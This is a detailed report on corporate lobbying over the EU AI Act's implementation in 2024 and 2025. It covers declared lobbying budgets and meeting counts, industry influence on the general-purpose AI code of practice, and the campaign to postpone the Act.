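# Industry lobbying over the implementation of the EU AI Act and the Digital Omnibus, 2024 to 2025

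## What the AI Act left to be decided, and how lobbying on it is counted

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later, in stages, and many of the detailed rules for applying them did not yet exist. Technology companies, industrial firms and their trade associations lobbied over the content of those rules and when the duties would begin. They lobbied first over a code of practice for developers of large AI models, then, in 2025, for a delay, and then over the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act and other digital laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 19 November 2025.

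### The timetable and the missing rules

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring, and regulates high-risk systems strictly. A system is high-risk if it is used in certain areas, such as hiring or policing, or if it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift. The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop models usable for many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the large-scale risks these models carry, which the Act calls systemic risk.

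The original timetable ran over three years:

| Date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

The Act sets goals for high-risk systems but gives little engineering detail. For instance, a provider must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the law gives no number. Harmonised standards were meant to fill this gap. Private standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and the committee's delays later became a main argument for postponing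 the Act. The Commission also had to issue guidelines for companies on how it interprets the law, including which systems count as high-risk. These guidelines do not bind the courts, but a company would be unwise to ignore them.

The third matter left open was the code of practice for general-purpose models. It came out of the last round of negotiations in December 2023, when France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models and the European Parliament's negotiators insisted on them. As a compromise, the Act set briefly worded duties on documentation and copyright, plus testing and risk reduction for models with systemic risk. It left a voluntary code to spell out how providers could show that they meet these duties.

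None of these instruments needed a vote in Parliament, so a company that wanted to change them had reason to approach Commission officials, expert drafters and committee members as well as legislators. Much of that contact is less publicly documented than the passage of a law.

### Who lobbies, and who does the counting

The five American Big Tech companies, Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, lobby in their own names and through associations. CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of the US-based Computer & Communications Industry Association, and Dot Europe represents internet companies. DigitalEurope has the largest budget and the broadest membership of the three. In *The Lobby Network*, Bank, Duffy and colleagues (2021) found that its members included all five Big Tech firms as well as Airbus and Bayer. European industrial firms also have a stake in the Act, because a manufacturer that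 builds AI into a machine can fall under the high-risk rules without training a large model. AI developers are newer to Brussels. In *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, Stieffatre (2025) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI among the recent arrivals.

Most of the figures on this lobbying come from two campaign groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, in Brussels, says it exposes and challenges the disproportionate influence of corporations over EU policy. LobbyControl, in Cologne, says it informs the public about lobbying in Germany and the EU and argues for a transparent democracy. Both groups take sides, and in their 2021 study they called for tools to break up the digital monopolies and for limits on lobby meetings where one side dominates. But their spending totals are based on what companies themselves declare, and the groups publish their method, so readers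 can check the arithmetic.

### From declared bands to a total

The declarations are published in the Transparency Register, a public database run jointly by the Commission, the Parliament and the Council of national governments. Registration is voluntary in law, but organisations must register if they want to meet senior Commission officials. Companies and trade associations declare their interests, their lobbying staff and their annual spending on lobbying the EU institutions. Since September 2021, campaign groups, think tanks and others that describe themselves as non-commercial have instead declared their total budget and main funders, according to LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). The register therefore does not allow a direct comparison between industry's lobbying budget and that of its critics.

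Companies declare their lobbying spending as a band, for example €300,000 to €399,999, and the groups turn the bands into a total. For the first study, Bank and colleagues started from a list of 1,277 registered companies with an interest in digital policy. They kept those whose business is based on digital goods or services, dropped most banks, investment firms, publishers and broadcasters, and added missing members of the main digital associations. They then counted the lower end of each band, so the company in the example counts as €300,000. The exception was the lowest band, from zero to €9,999, for which they used the midpoint, about €5,000. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) gives the same rule for the second study, and the groups kept it for the third. This method understates what registrants declare. The difference hardly matters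 for Meta, but a firm in the band from €100,000 to €199,999 may spend nearly twice what the groups count.

The three studies produced this series:

| Study | Declared yearly spending | Change | Organisations | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €97 million | | 612 | €158,000 |
| 2023 | €113 million | +16.5% | 651 | €174,000 |
| 2025 | €151 million | +33.6% | 733 | €206,000 |

That is a rise of about 56% over four years. The annual growth rate doubled, from roughly 8% in the first interval to 16% in the second. The totals are not adjusted for inflation, which was high in 2022 and 2023 and accounts for part of the increase.

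The averages are less reliable than they look because the €97 million does not cover all 612 organisations of 2021. Bank and colleagues left out the budgets of 69 companies mainly from other sectors, 84 organisations had no entry in the register, and 18 gave no figure. Depending on how far these groups overlap, the money came from between 441 and 510 organisations, an average of €190,000 to €220,000 each. Even this average is not typical, since three quarters of the companies declared less than €200,000.

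A second problem is that the counts for 2023 differ. The groups counted 651 organisations at the time, but Marinescu (2025), in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*, an account of the third study, gives 565. The gap of 86 is close to the 84 unregistered companies in the first sample, so the groups may have stopped counting such companies, though this is a guess. If the 2023 count was 651, the list grew by 13% by 2025 and the average budget by 19%. If it was 565, the list grew by 30% and the average budget by only 3%, so total spending rose at almost the same rate as the number of organisations.

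Some of the extra names on the register were real newcomers, such as the AI developers. Others may have stayed off it until December 2024, when the EU gave them a reason to join by extending its transparency requirements to meetings with mid-level Commission officials. Marinescu mentions both causes, but nobody has estimated how much of the €38 million rise came from each.

### The largest budgets

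Meta declares the highest lobbying spending of any single company, at €10 million or more. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* lists Microsoft, Apple and Amazon next at €7 million each, followed by Qualcomm and Google at €4.5 million each. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) names DigitalEurope, Telefónica, Intel and Samsung as the rest of the top ten. Amazon's declared spending has risen the most since 2023, by over €4.2 million, while Microsoft's and Meta's rose by about €2 million each.

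The groups' figures only partly support their description of the growth as concentrated in Big Tech. The ten largest spenders went from €40 million to €49 million between 2023 and 2025, but their share of the total fell from 35% to 32%. The five Big Tech firms declared €22.75 million in the 2021 study and €35.5 million in the 2025 one. This 56% rise matched that of the industry as a whole, so their share stayed at a little under a quarter. Google's budget fell over those four years, from €5.75 million to €4.5 million.

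Staff numbers rose too, from 699 to 890 full-time equivalents between 2023 and 2025. Two people who each lobby half the week count as one full-time equivalent. Campaigners compare the 890 with the 720 members of the European Parliament. The comparison is loose because the lobbyists work for 733 organisations that often want different things, and members have their own staff.

Industry representatives explain the growth differently. In The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*, DigitalEurope's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, attributed her association's growth to the digitalisation of European manufacturing, defence, healthcare and other sectors. She also said there was "huge concern" among European chief executives about complex and fragmented rules. Amazon told the paper that it engages on issues that matter to its customers and sellers.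 In the article, neither disputed the figures.

Companies fill in the declarations themselves, and the register's staff check only some of them. LobbyControl suspects widespread under-reporting and cites firms such as the airline KLM, which declares a Brussels office and three full-time lobbyists on a budget of €100,000 to €199,999. Other declarations are too high. After the two groups complained in 2025, corrections across all sectors came to €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million was additions. The rest was reductions and deleted entries, so overstatements made up about 95% of the corrected errors by value. The groups now remove implausibly large entries before compiling their ranking of top spenders, and they removed 16 in 2026.

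The figures also often leave out lobbying of national governments on EU matters, which is important for the AI Act because those governments did much to shape the compromise of December 2023. Each company declares a single budget for all its EU lobbying, so the €151 million covers work on data protection, online platforms, competition, telecoms and consumer law as well as AI. No one outside the companies knows what share went to the AI Act.

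In June 2026 the two groups published a smaller figure for the tech industry, €73 million. It comes from a different series, which covers every industry but only organisations that declare at least €1 million, so the lower figure does not show that spending collapsed. The series included 23 tech organisations, compared with the 733 behind the €151 million. In the 2025 study, the organisations outside the top ten accounted for €102 million, and nearly all of them declared less than €1 million.

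Declared budgets rose among companies that appear in both series. Amazon's went from €7 million to €9 million and Apple's from €7 million to €8 million. The 23 tech organisations together declared 58% more than the sector's top spenders did in 2020. The league across all sectors also grew, from 162 organisations declaring €343 million in Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU’s lobby league table* (2025) to 173 declaring €381.75 million in 2026. Tech narrowly led that league, and finance came second with €66.75 million.

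### Counting meetings

The groups also count contacts with officials and politicians. Marinescu reports that from January to June 2025, Big Tech had 146 meetings with senior Commission officials, more than one per working day, and 232 with members of Parliament. Amazon had 43 of the Commission meetings, Microsoft 36, Google 35, Apple 29 and Meta 27.

Those five numbers add up to 170, which is 24 more than the total of 146. The most likely reason is that companies sometimes attended together, so that one meeting counts once in the total but once for each company in the room. AppleInsider writes that Apple's lobbyists "took part in" 29 of the 146, which is consistent with this. Six meetings with all five companies would produce the surplus, and so would 24 meetings with two. The Parliament figures have a smaller surplus. Meta's 63, Amazon's 49, Google's and Apple's 47 each and Microsoft's 34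 add up to 240, eight more than the total of 232. The explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, but double-counting of this kind would not affect either total.

AI came up in 58 of the Commission meetings, or 40%, in the months when the code of practice was being finalised. Data centres and cloud services were next with 23, followed by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, with 17. Some of the meetings that mention AI may have been about investment or computing capacity rather than the AI Act. A count of topics also does not show what a company asked for or how the official replied.

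Published counts miss many lobbying contacts. Until December 2024, only commissioners, their private offices and the heads of departments had to publish their meetings. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* describes the extension of that duty to all managers, about 1,100 more officials. Staff below management level, including people who work on the details of guidelines and codes, are still exempt. 9to5Mac's *Apple spent $8M lobbying the EU last year and had 76 meetings* reports that the groups that compiled the counts believe they are almost certainly too low for this reason. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU’s ear?* (2026) points out that members of Parliament enter the same organisation under different names, so nobody can match their meetings consistently to the register.

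The 146 meetings are few compared with all Commission lobbying. EUmatrix's *EU Policy Engagement Index* (2025) draws on more than 7,000 declared meetings with outside interests of every kind between December 2024 and April 2025, although it covers a different period and possibly a different range of officials. Among individual companies, Google had 302 meetings with the Commission and Parliament after the 2024 European election, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any European company, according to a Financial Times analysis summarised in Andersen's *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (2026). Companies accounted for 40% of meetings with commissioners' private offices in 2025 and business associations for another 29%, according to figures that LobbyControl takes from the news service Table.Media. The share of non-governmental organisations was 16%, down from 22% under the previous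 Commission.

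## The code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Signing the code of practice gives providers of general-purpose AI models a way to prove that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which have applied since 2 August 2025 whether or not a provider signs. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. The Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, according to its notice *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Providers that don't sign must show compliance by other means, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. They therefore have to convince the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, that their own methods are good enough.

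Signing the code gives a company only a limited advantage. Under the code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The Commission also could not demand information or order a recall until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), so a company that refused to sign risked little in the first year.

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who wrote the safety chapter assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their closing statement in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an online edition of the text by one of the vice-chairs.

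### The drafting process and who had access to it

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the matter. About 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society could comment on their work.

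The first draft came out in November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The third was about three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text was due by 2 May but appeared on 10 July, 23 days before the duties took effect.

All participants could respond in writing. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. But the deadlines were short. Participants had until 15 January to answer the second draft, a period that included the Christmas holidays, and 19 days to answer the third.

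In-person access to the drafters was less equal. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation published by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl on 30 April 2025, draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers. It reports that the AI Office invited model providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, while the other organisations, about 350, attended working group meetings and large plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand through the app Slido and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. During the meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Sources told the groups that participants never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a promise that they would.

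Civil society organisations had their own workshop on 24 March 2025, after the third draft was published and six days before the deadline for comments. In *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice*, the consumer organisation BEUC thanked the organisers for the workshop but acknowledged that there was limited scope left for substantial changes.

Google, by contrast, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". This was true by headcount. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of workshop invitees, so the list had just over 30 names, and other organisations outnumbered the providers by roughly ten to one. But the providers, unlike most of the other organisations, spoke directly with the people writing the text.

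The Commission rejected the groups' account. In Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same channels. His claim is accurate for the surveys but hard to reconcile with the drafts, which list "provider workshops" as a separate part of the process. A better defence is that the providers had to carry out the measures and knew what was technically feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

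Near the end of the drafting, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the code. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a senior Commission official, so he may well have had good information, but the article cites no document for the claim.

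### Discrimination and copyright in the successive drafts

The groups' main evidence of influence comes from comparing lobby papers with the drafts. The table compares two of the companies' requests with the texts, with copyright split into two rows. The entries for the third draft are based on the groups' account.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
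|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the mandatory list of systemic risks | Moved to risks for "potential consideration" | Off the mandatory list, but providers must draw on it as an example when looking for further risks |
| Datasets from third parties | "Due diligence", carried out through reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No measure |
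| Copyright infringement by users and models | Ban on infringing uses, best efforts to prevent infringing output | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output | Ban on infringing uses, technical safeguards against infringing output |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed five risks that providers had to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. Its example of the last was a model that discriminates against large numbers of people when used in high-stakes automated decisions. Other risks to fundamental rights, such as surveillance, were in a separate category that providers only had to consider.

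Google and Microsoft used identical wording in papers for national governments to argue that discrimination belonged in the weaker category. They had evidently coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association. The third draft moved it there. From then on, providers had to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

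This sequence does not prove that the two papers caused the change. The drafters had 336 responses to consider, and they also had a legal argument for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and a much weaker model can also discriminate. The safety chairs seem to have held this view, because they ask the Commission in their closing statement to confirm that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

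The legal argument does not settle the matter either. The second draft, from December, lists the same criterion among those the drafters used to choose the five risks, and they still included discrimination. The definition in the Act did not change over the winter, but the drafters applied it more strictly after a round of feedback in which at least two large companies had asked for this result.

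In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected to the stricter reading. It argued that the approach made the code an international outlier, and pointed out that the Act acknowledges international approaches that treat harmful bias and discrimination as risks.

The final safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), omits discrimination from its mandatory list of four risks. However, each signatory must also compile a list of other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on named examples, which include non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. The signatory then decides which of these risks are systemic and analyses them in the same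 way as the mandatory four.

That is firmer than "potential consideration", though the provider still makes the judgement. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 had raised this problem with the third draft, asking who would decide what is foreseeable. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, from Chair AI Regulation, presents a paper by the researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, who also finds terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" ambiguous and asks whether providers will exploit this.

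The rest of the safety chapter is demanding. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must identify and analyse its systemic risks, test the model, and judge the results against acceptance criteria the signatory has set and justified. If the risks are unacceptable, it must reduce them and assess the model again. It must also send the AI Office a report on each model, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

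### Copyright

Copyright was more heavily contested. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter in a document for the Swedish government. Google and Microsoft objected to measures on due diligence for third-party datasets and lawful access to protected works, which they said would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked that due diligence be subject to "reasonable efforts".

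According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the third draft gave the companies much of this by replacing due diligence with reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. But "reasonable efforts" was not a new limit. The measure in the second draft was already headed "Make reasonable efforts to assess the copyright compliance of third-party datasets". It required "a copyright due diligence", which it described as reasonable and proportionate efforts to get assurances from the supplier and check that they were plausible. Without sufficient assurances, the provider was to look at random samples of the data, but the draft expressly ruled out a work-by-work check. The third draft removed the legal term "due diligence" and, it seems, the checking of assurances and samples.

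The final code favoured the companies more than the groups could have known in April. None of its five copyright measures requires a provider to check a dataset that it gets from someone else. Copyright law still applies to such data, so a company that trains on a purchased collection of pirated books may still be liable. But a signatory can now follow the copyright chapter without asking the seller where the books came from. The code also no longer requires companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, and only encourages them to do so.

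Elsewhere, the final text is stricter than the third draft. It restores the ban on infringing uses and requires providers to add technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training material. Providers' web crawlers may not bypass paywalls and must follow robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may collect from a website. They must also avoid sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers, a narrower group than the "widely known" piracy sites of the second draft.

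In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that model providers had "obtained important concessions". He said the final draft nevertheless included important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

### Other requests

The same unsigned paper criticised the second draft's performance indicators, such as a target that a company's safety framework contain procedures for 100% of the relevant commitments. The chairs dropped all the indicators from the third draft, told participants not to expect them back, and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

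The paper also opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments, but industry largely lost on this point. The final code requires independent outside evaluators to test a model unless either the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed or was on the market before the code, or the provider has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

Developers also differed in what they wanted. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that was on the workshop list, published a comment on the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025). Hugging Face worried that weaker transparency requirements would hurt smaller companies and organisations.

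*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an academic paper, gives the campaigners some general support. It concludes that industry participation shaped the code "to a significant extent" and that the text leaves providers considerable discretion. However, its references for this part include the article by Nemitz and Oueslati, so it is not fully independent of the critics.

### The threat not to sign

The companies' strongest bargaining tool was that the code was voluntary. If the largest developers had refused to sign, the code would have embarrassed the Commission and been of little use to the AI Office. A civil society participant told the campaign groups that without their signatures the code would be "a joke", and that the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign".

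Companies used the threat of not signing the code as leverage. Meta's chief lobbyist said that it would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. The law firm Slaughter and May reported in *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. Civil society groups had no equivalent threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but other organisations stayed because they feared that leaving would only weaken the text.

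The political climate also helped the companies. The US government pressed the Commission over the code, and the Commission had made simpler rules a priority. The European Parliament's research service called the code's political situation challenging for that reason (EPRS, 2025). In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

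The Commission also had bargaining power. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, it could issue binding common rules instead. It could also give the finished code general validity even if no company signed it. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission should not "underplay its hand", since companies that refused to sign would still have to obey the Act and would find it harder to prove that they did. But this argument relied on the Commission being willing to impose rules just when it was promising to cut them.

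Most of the large developers signed the code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported 26 signatories at the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Google signed while repeating its concerns about the effect on innovation. The European Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, and gives no reason for the difference. Three of the five Big Tech companies are on it. Apple is not, although it was invited to the provider workshops.

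Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. According to Newswav, it said the code would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI". It had earlier called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and argued that the requirements went beyond the Act. In June 2026, *MÖVE* (2026), a study of language models for the German public sector, still listed Meta as having decided against signing.

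Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It must therefore prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. This choice fits the view that developers found copyright harder to accept than safety testing.

It is uncertain whether signing the code has changed providers' behaviour. *MÖVE* compared public information about 39 models, 18 of them from signatories, and found average scores of 27.6 for signatories and 26.3 for the rest. Almost all of the difference came from information about how a model may be used, which commercial providers publish anyway. Signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs. But the code only encourages providers to publish their documentation. They mainly have to provide it to the AI Office and to companies that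 build on their models, and a comparison of public information would miss any improvement in what those recipients get.

### The complaint about the contractors

The AI Office hired a consortium to help run the process, made up of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. According to insiders, the three managed relations with participants, collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. They could affect which comments the drafters noticed, though they did not write the code themselves.

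Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to companies that the code would cover. In 2023 Microsoft chose Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, and at the end of 2024 Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. All five Big Tech companies were corporate members of CEPS, each paying €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

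Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced that on 4 June 2025 they would file a complaint with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports their argument that the Commission should reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest. EU financial rules require this if the interest could affect the contractor's ability to work impartially. Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor* describes a precedent from 2020, when the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not properly considered conflicts of interest before hiring the investment company BlackRock for a study on banking rules.

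Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the Parliament, was more cautious. He told the groups that such ties do not "necessarily and automatically" amount to a conflict, and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. He thought the arrangement was not illegal but could be politically problematic, and that it was important to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. The Commission did not answer the groups' questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, and the other two did not reply.

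No decision by the Ombudsman on this complaint is publicly known. The complaint is not among the three ongoing AI inquiries she listed in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One of those inquiries concerns a different point in the code. She opened it on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026) after a member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to excuse providers in some circumstances from recording energy use, which the Act requires. The Commission had told the member that it could only judge the code as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The unsigned industry paper had also called detailed energy disclosure disproportionate, though nothing published so far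 connects the paper to the exemption.

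## The campaign to postpone the Act

While the experts were finishing the code, companies and several governments called on the EU to "stop the clock" by amending the Act so that its duties would apply later. The Commission cannot change the dates alone because they are part of the Act's text. It has to propose an amending law, which the Parliament and the Council must adopt before the old date arrives. Otherwise the duties start on time, even if everyone expects a delay.

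The EU had just postponed parts of two sustainability laws. One requires companies to report on their environmental and social effects, and the other requires large companies to check their supply chains for abuses. The Commission proposed the delay on 26 February 2025, Parliament used an urgent procedure, and the delay became law in mid-April, less than two months later. Companies due to report for the first time in 2026 or 2027 got two more years, and the largest companies got one more year before the supply-chain duties applied to them.

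On the same day, the Commission had proposed a second law that would exempt about 80% of the companies covered by the reporting rules. The delay spared them from preparing for duties they might soon lose. But it also gave legislators time to weaken the rules before most companies had applied them, and a pause in the AI Act could have the same effect.

### Pressure from Washington and from EU governments

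On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also criticised the EU's rules on technology. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) includes the AI Act among these rules.

In April the US Mission to the EU followed with a letter to the Commission and several European governments. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* that the Mission's main demand was for the EU not to adopt the code of practice in its current form. The Commission confirmed to reporters that it had received the letter (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook*, 2025). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the US suggested streamlining the code and deleting certain provisions.

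The US government attacked the content of the code, as Google and Meta did, but none of these accounts mentions a US request to postpone the Act. DLA Piper expected international pressure for a pause to grow and thought the dispute could extend to tariff talks.

The first known proposals for a delay came from inside the EU. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, presented ministers with a paper on reforming digital law. Out-Law News' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the paper raised the possibility of pausing parts of the AI Act, as the EU had done with sustainability rules. IAPP reported that ministers discussed the idea in early June and that the Czech government asked for a delay of at least two years. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, warned that Europe could fall behind if it kept rolling out the Act under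 these conditions.

These governments raised the idea of postponement before the best-known company letter appeared, so that letter cannot have put it on the agenda. Companies may have lobbied the same governments earlier, but the EU's records rarely include such contacts.

### The letters of July 2025

At the start of July, a group of European technology executives, founders and investors called for a pause to the Act until there was legal clarity. They pointed to the delay to the code of practice and cited Kristersson, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025).

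A letter from much larger companies followed on 3 July, organised by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" endangered Europe's AI ambitions, and that the rules should not take effect before guidelines and standards were finished.

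Press reports give different numbers of signatories. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) gives 44 companies, heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* gives 46 companies and associations, and Out-Law News gives 50 business leaders. The initiative's website lists 58 names, probably because some signed after publication. Six of the 58 signed for associations or for the initiative itself, which leaves 52 companies.

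The signatories include Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral, Philips and TotalEnergies. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) names Siemens, but the signatory was Siemens Energy, a separate company. Another report listed Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but neither signed the letter, nor did any other Big Tech company.

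Heise online contrasted the letter with earlier lobbying against the Act, which it attributed mainly to large US companies. But it also noted in the same article that more than 150 managers of European companies had appealed to legislators in 2023 to reconsider the planned law.

The signatories wanted time to prepare, but they also wrote that a postponement would allow for "further simplification of the new rules" and said they had detailed proposals ready. The EU had followed the same order with its sustainability rules, delaying them before cutting them back.

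On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act. They included EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, which published the text as *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, considered a delay acceptable but feared that a long one would deprive the law of the momentum it needed to work.

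### What the companies wanted

The requests differed in length and in what would end the delay:

| Who asked | Requested delay | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 3 July letter | Two years | August 2027 for general-purpose models, August 2028 for most high-risk systems |
| Start-up founders and investors | A pause | When there is legal clarity |
| CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope | 12 months after standards or guidance appear | Depends on when they appear |
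| Meta | A pause | No fixed end |
| Google and other companies | A grace period for following the code | The Commission considered the end of 2025 |

Most of the companies behind the July letter use AI or build it into their products. Only a few, such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, develop large models themselves. Airlines and supermarket chains were mainly concerned about the high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring. The industrial signatories also asked the EU to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, although these fall on their suppliers and may even help the signatories, because model providers must give documentation to companies that build on their models.

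Big Tech's most urgent concern in July 2025 was the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which were due to start within weeks. Google wanted more time to follow the code of practice for these models, while Meta refused to sign it.

The two kinds of deadline also suit different companies. A manufacturer planning a new product line can work with a fixed date, even a distant one. A delay that runs from the publication of standards guarantees everyone time to read them, but nobody knows when it will end. It also gives companies a reason to let the standards run late, and some that would benefit have staff on the committee that writes them.

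### From refusal to proposal

The Commission rejected the calls on 4 July. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. The duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August. The code of practice had been published three weeks earlier, so the letter's complaint that it was missing no longer applied.

Regnier's statement was accurate about the law at the time, but his colleagues were already considering whether to delay the rules for high-risk systems. IAPP reports that another Commission spokesperson said all options remained open for the Digital Omnibus, which was then due by the end of the year. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had also said in an interview that she would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules. According to Out-Law News, her decision would depend partly on whether the standards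 were ready.

In September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk stage until the EU better understood its drawbacks. He was speaking on the first anniversary of his 2024 report on competitiveness, which the July letter had invoked and the Commission treated as a guide to its economic policy. He did not ask for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, and said that the code had helped to clarify companies' responsibilities.

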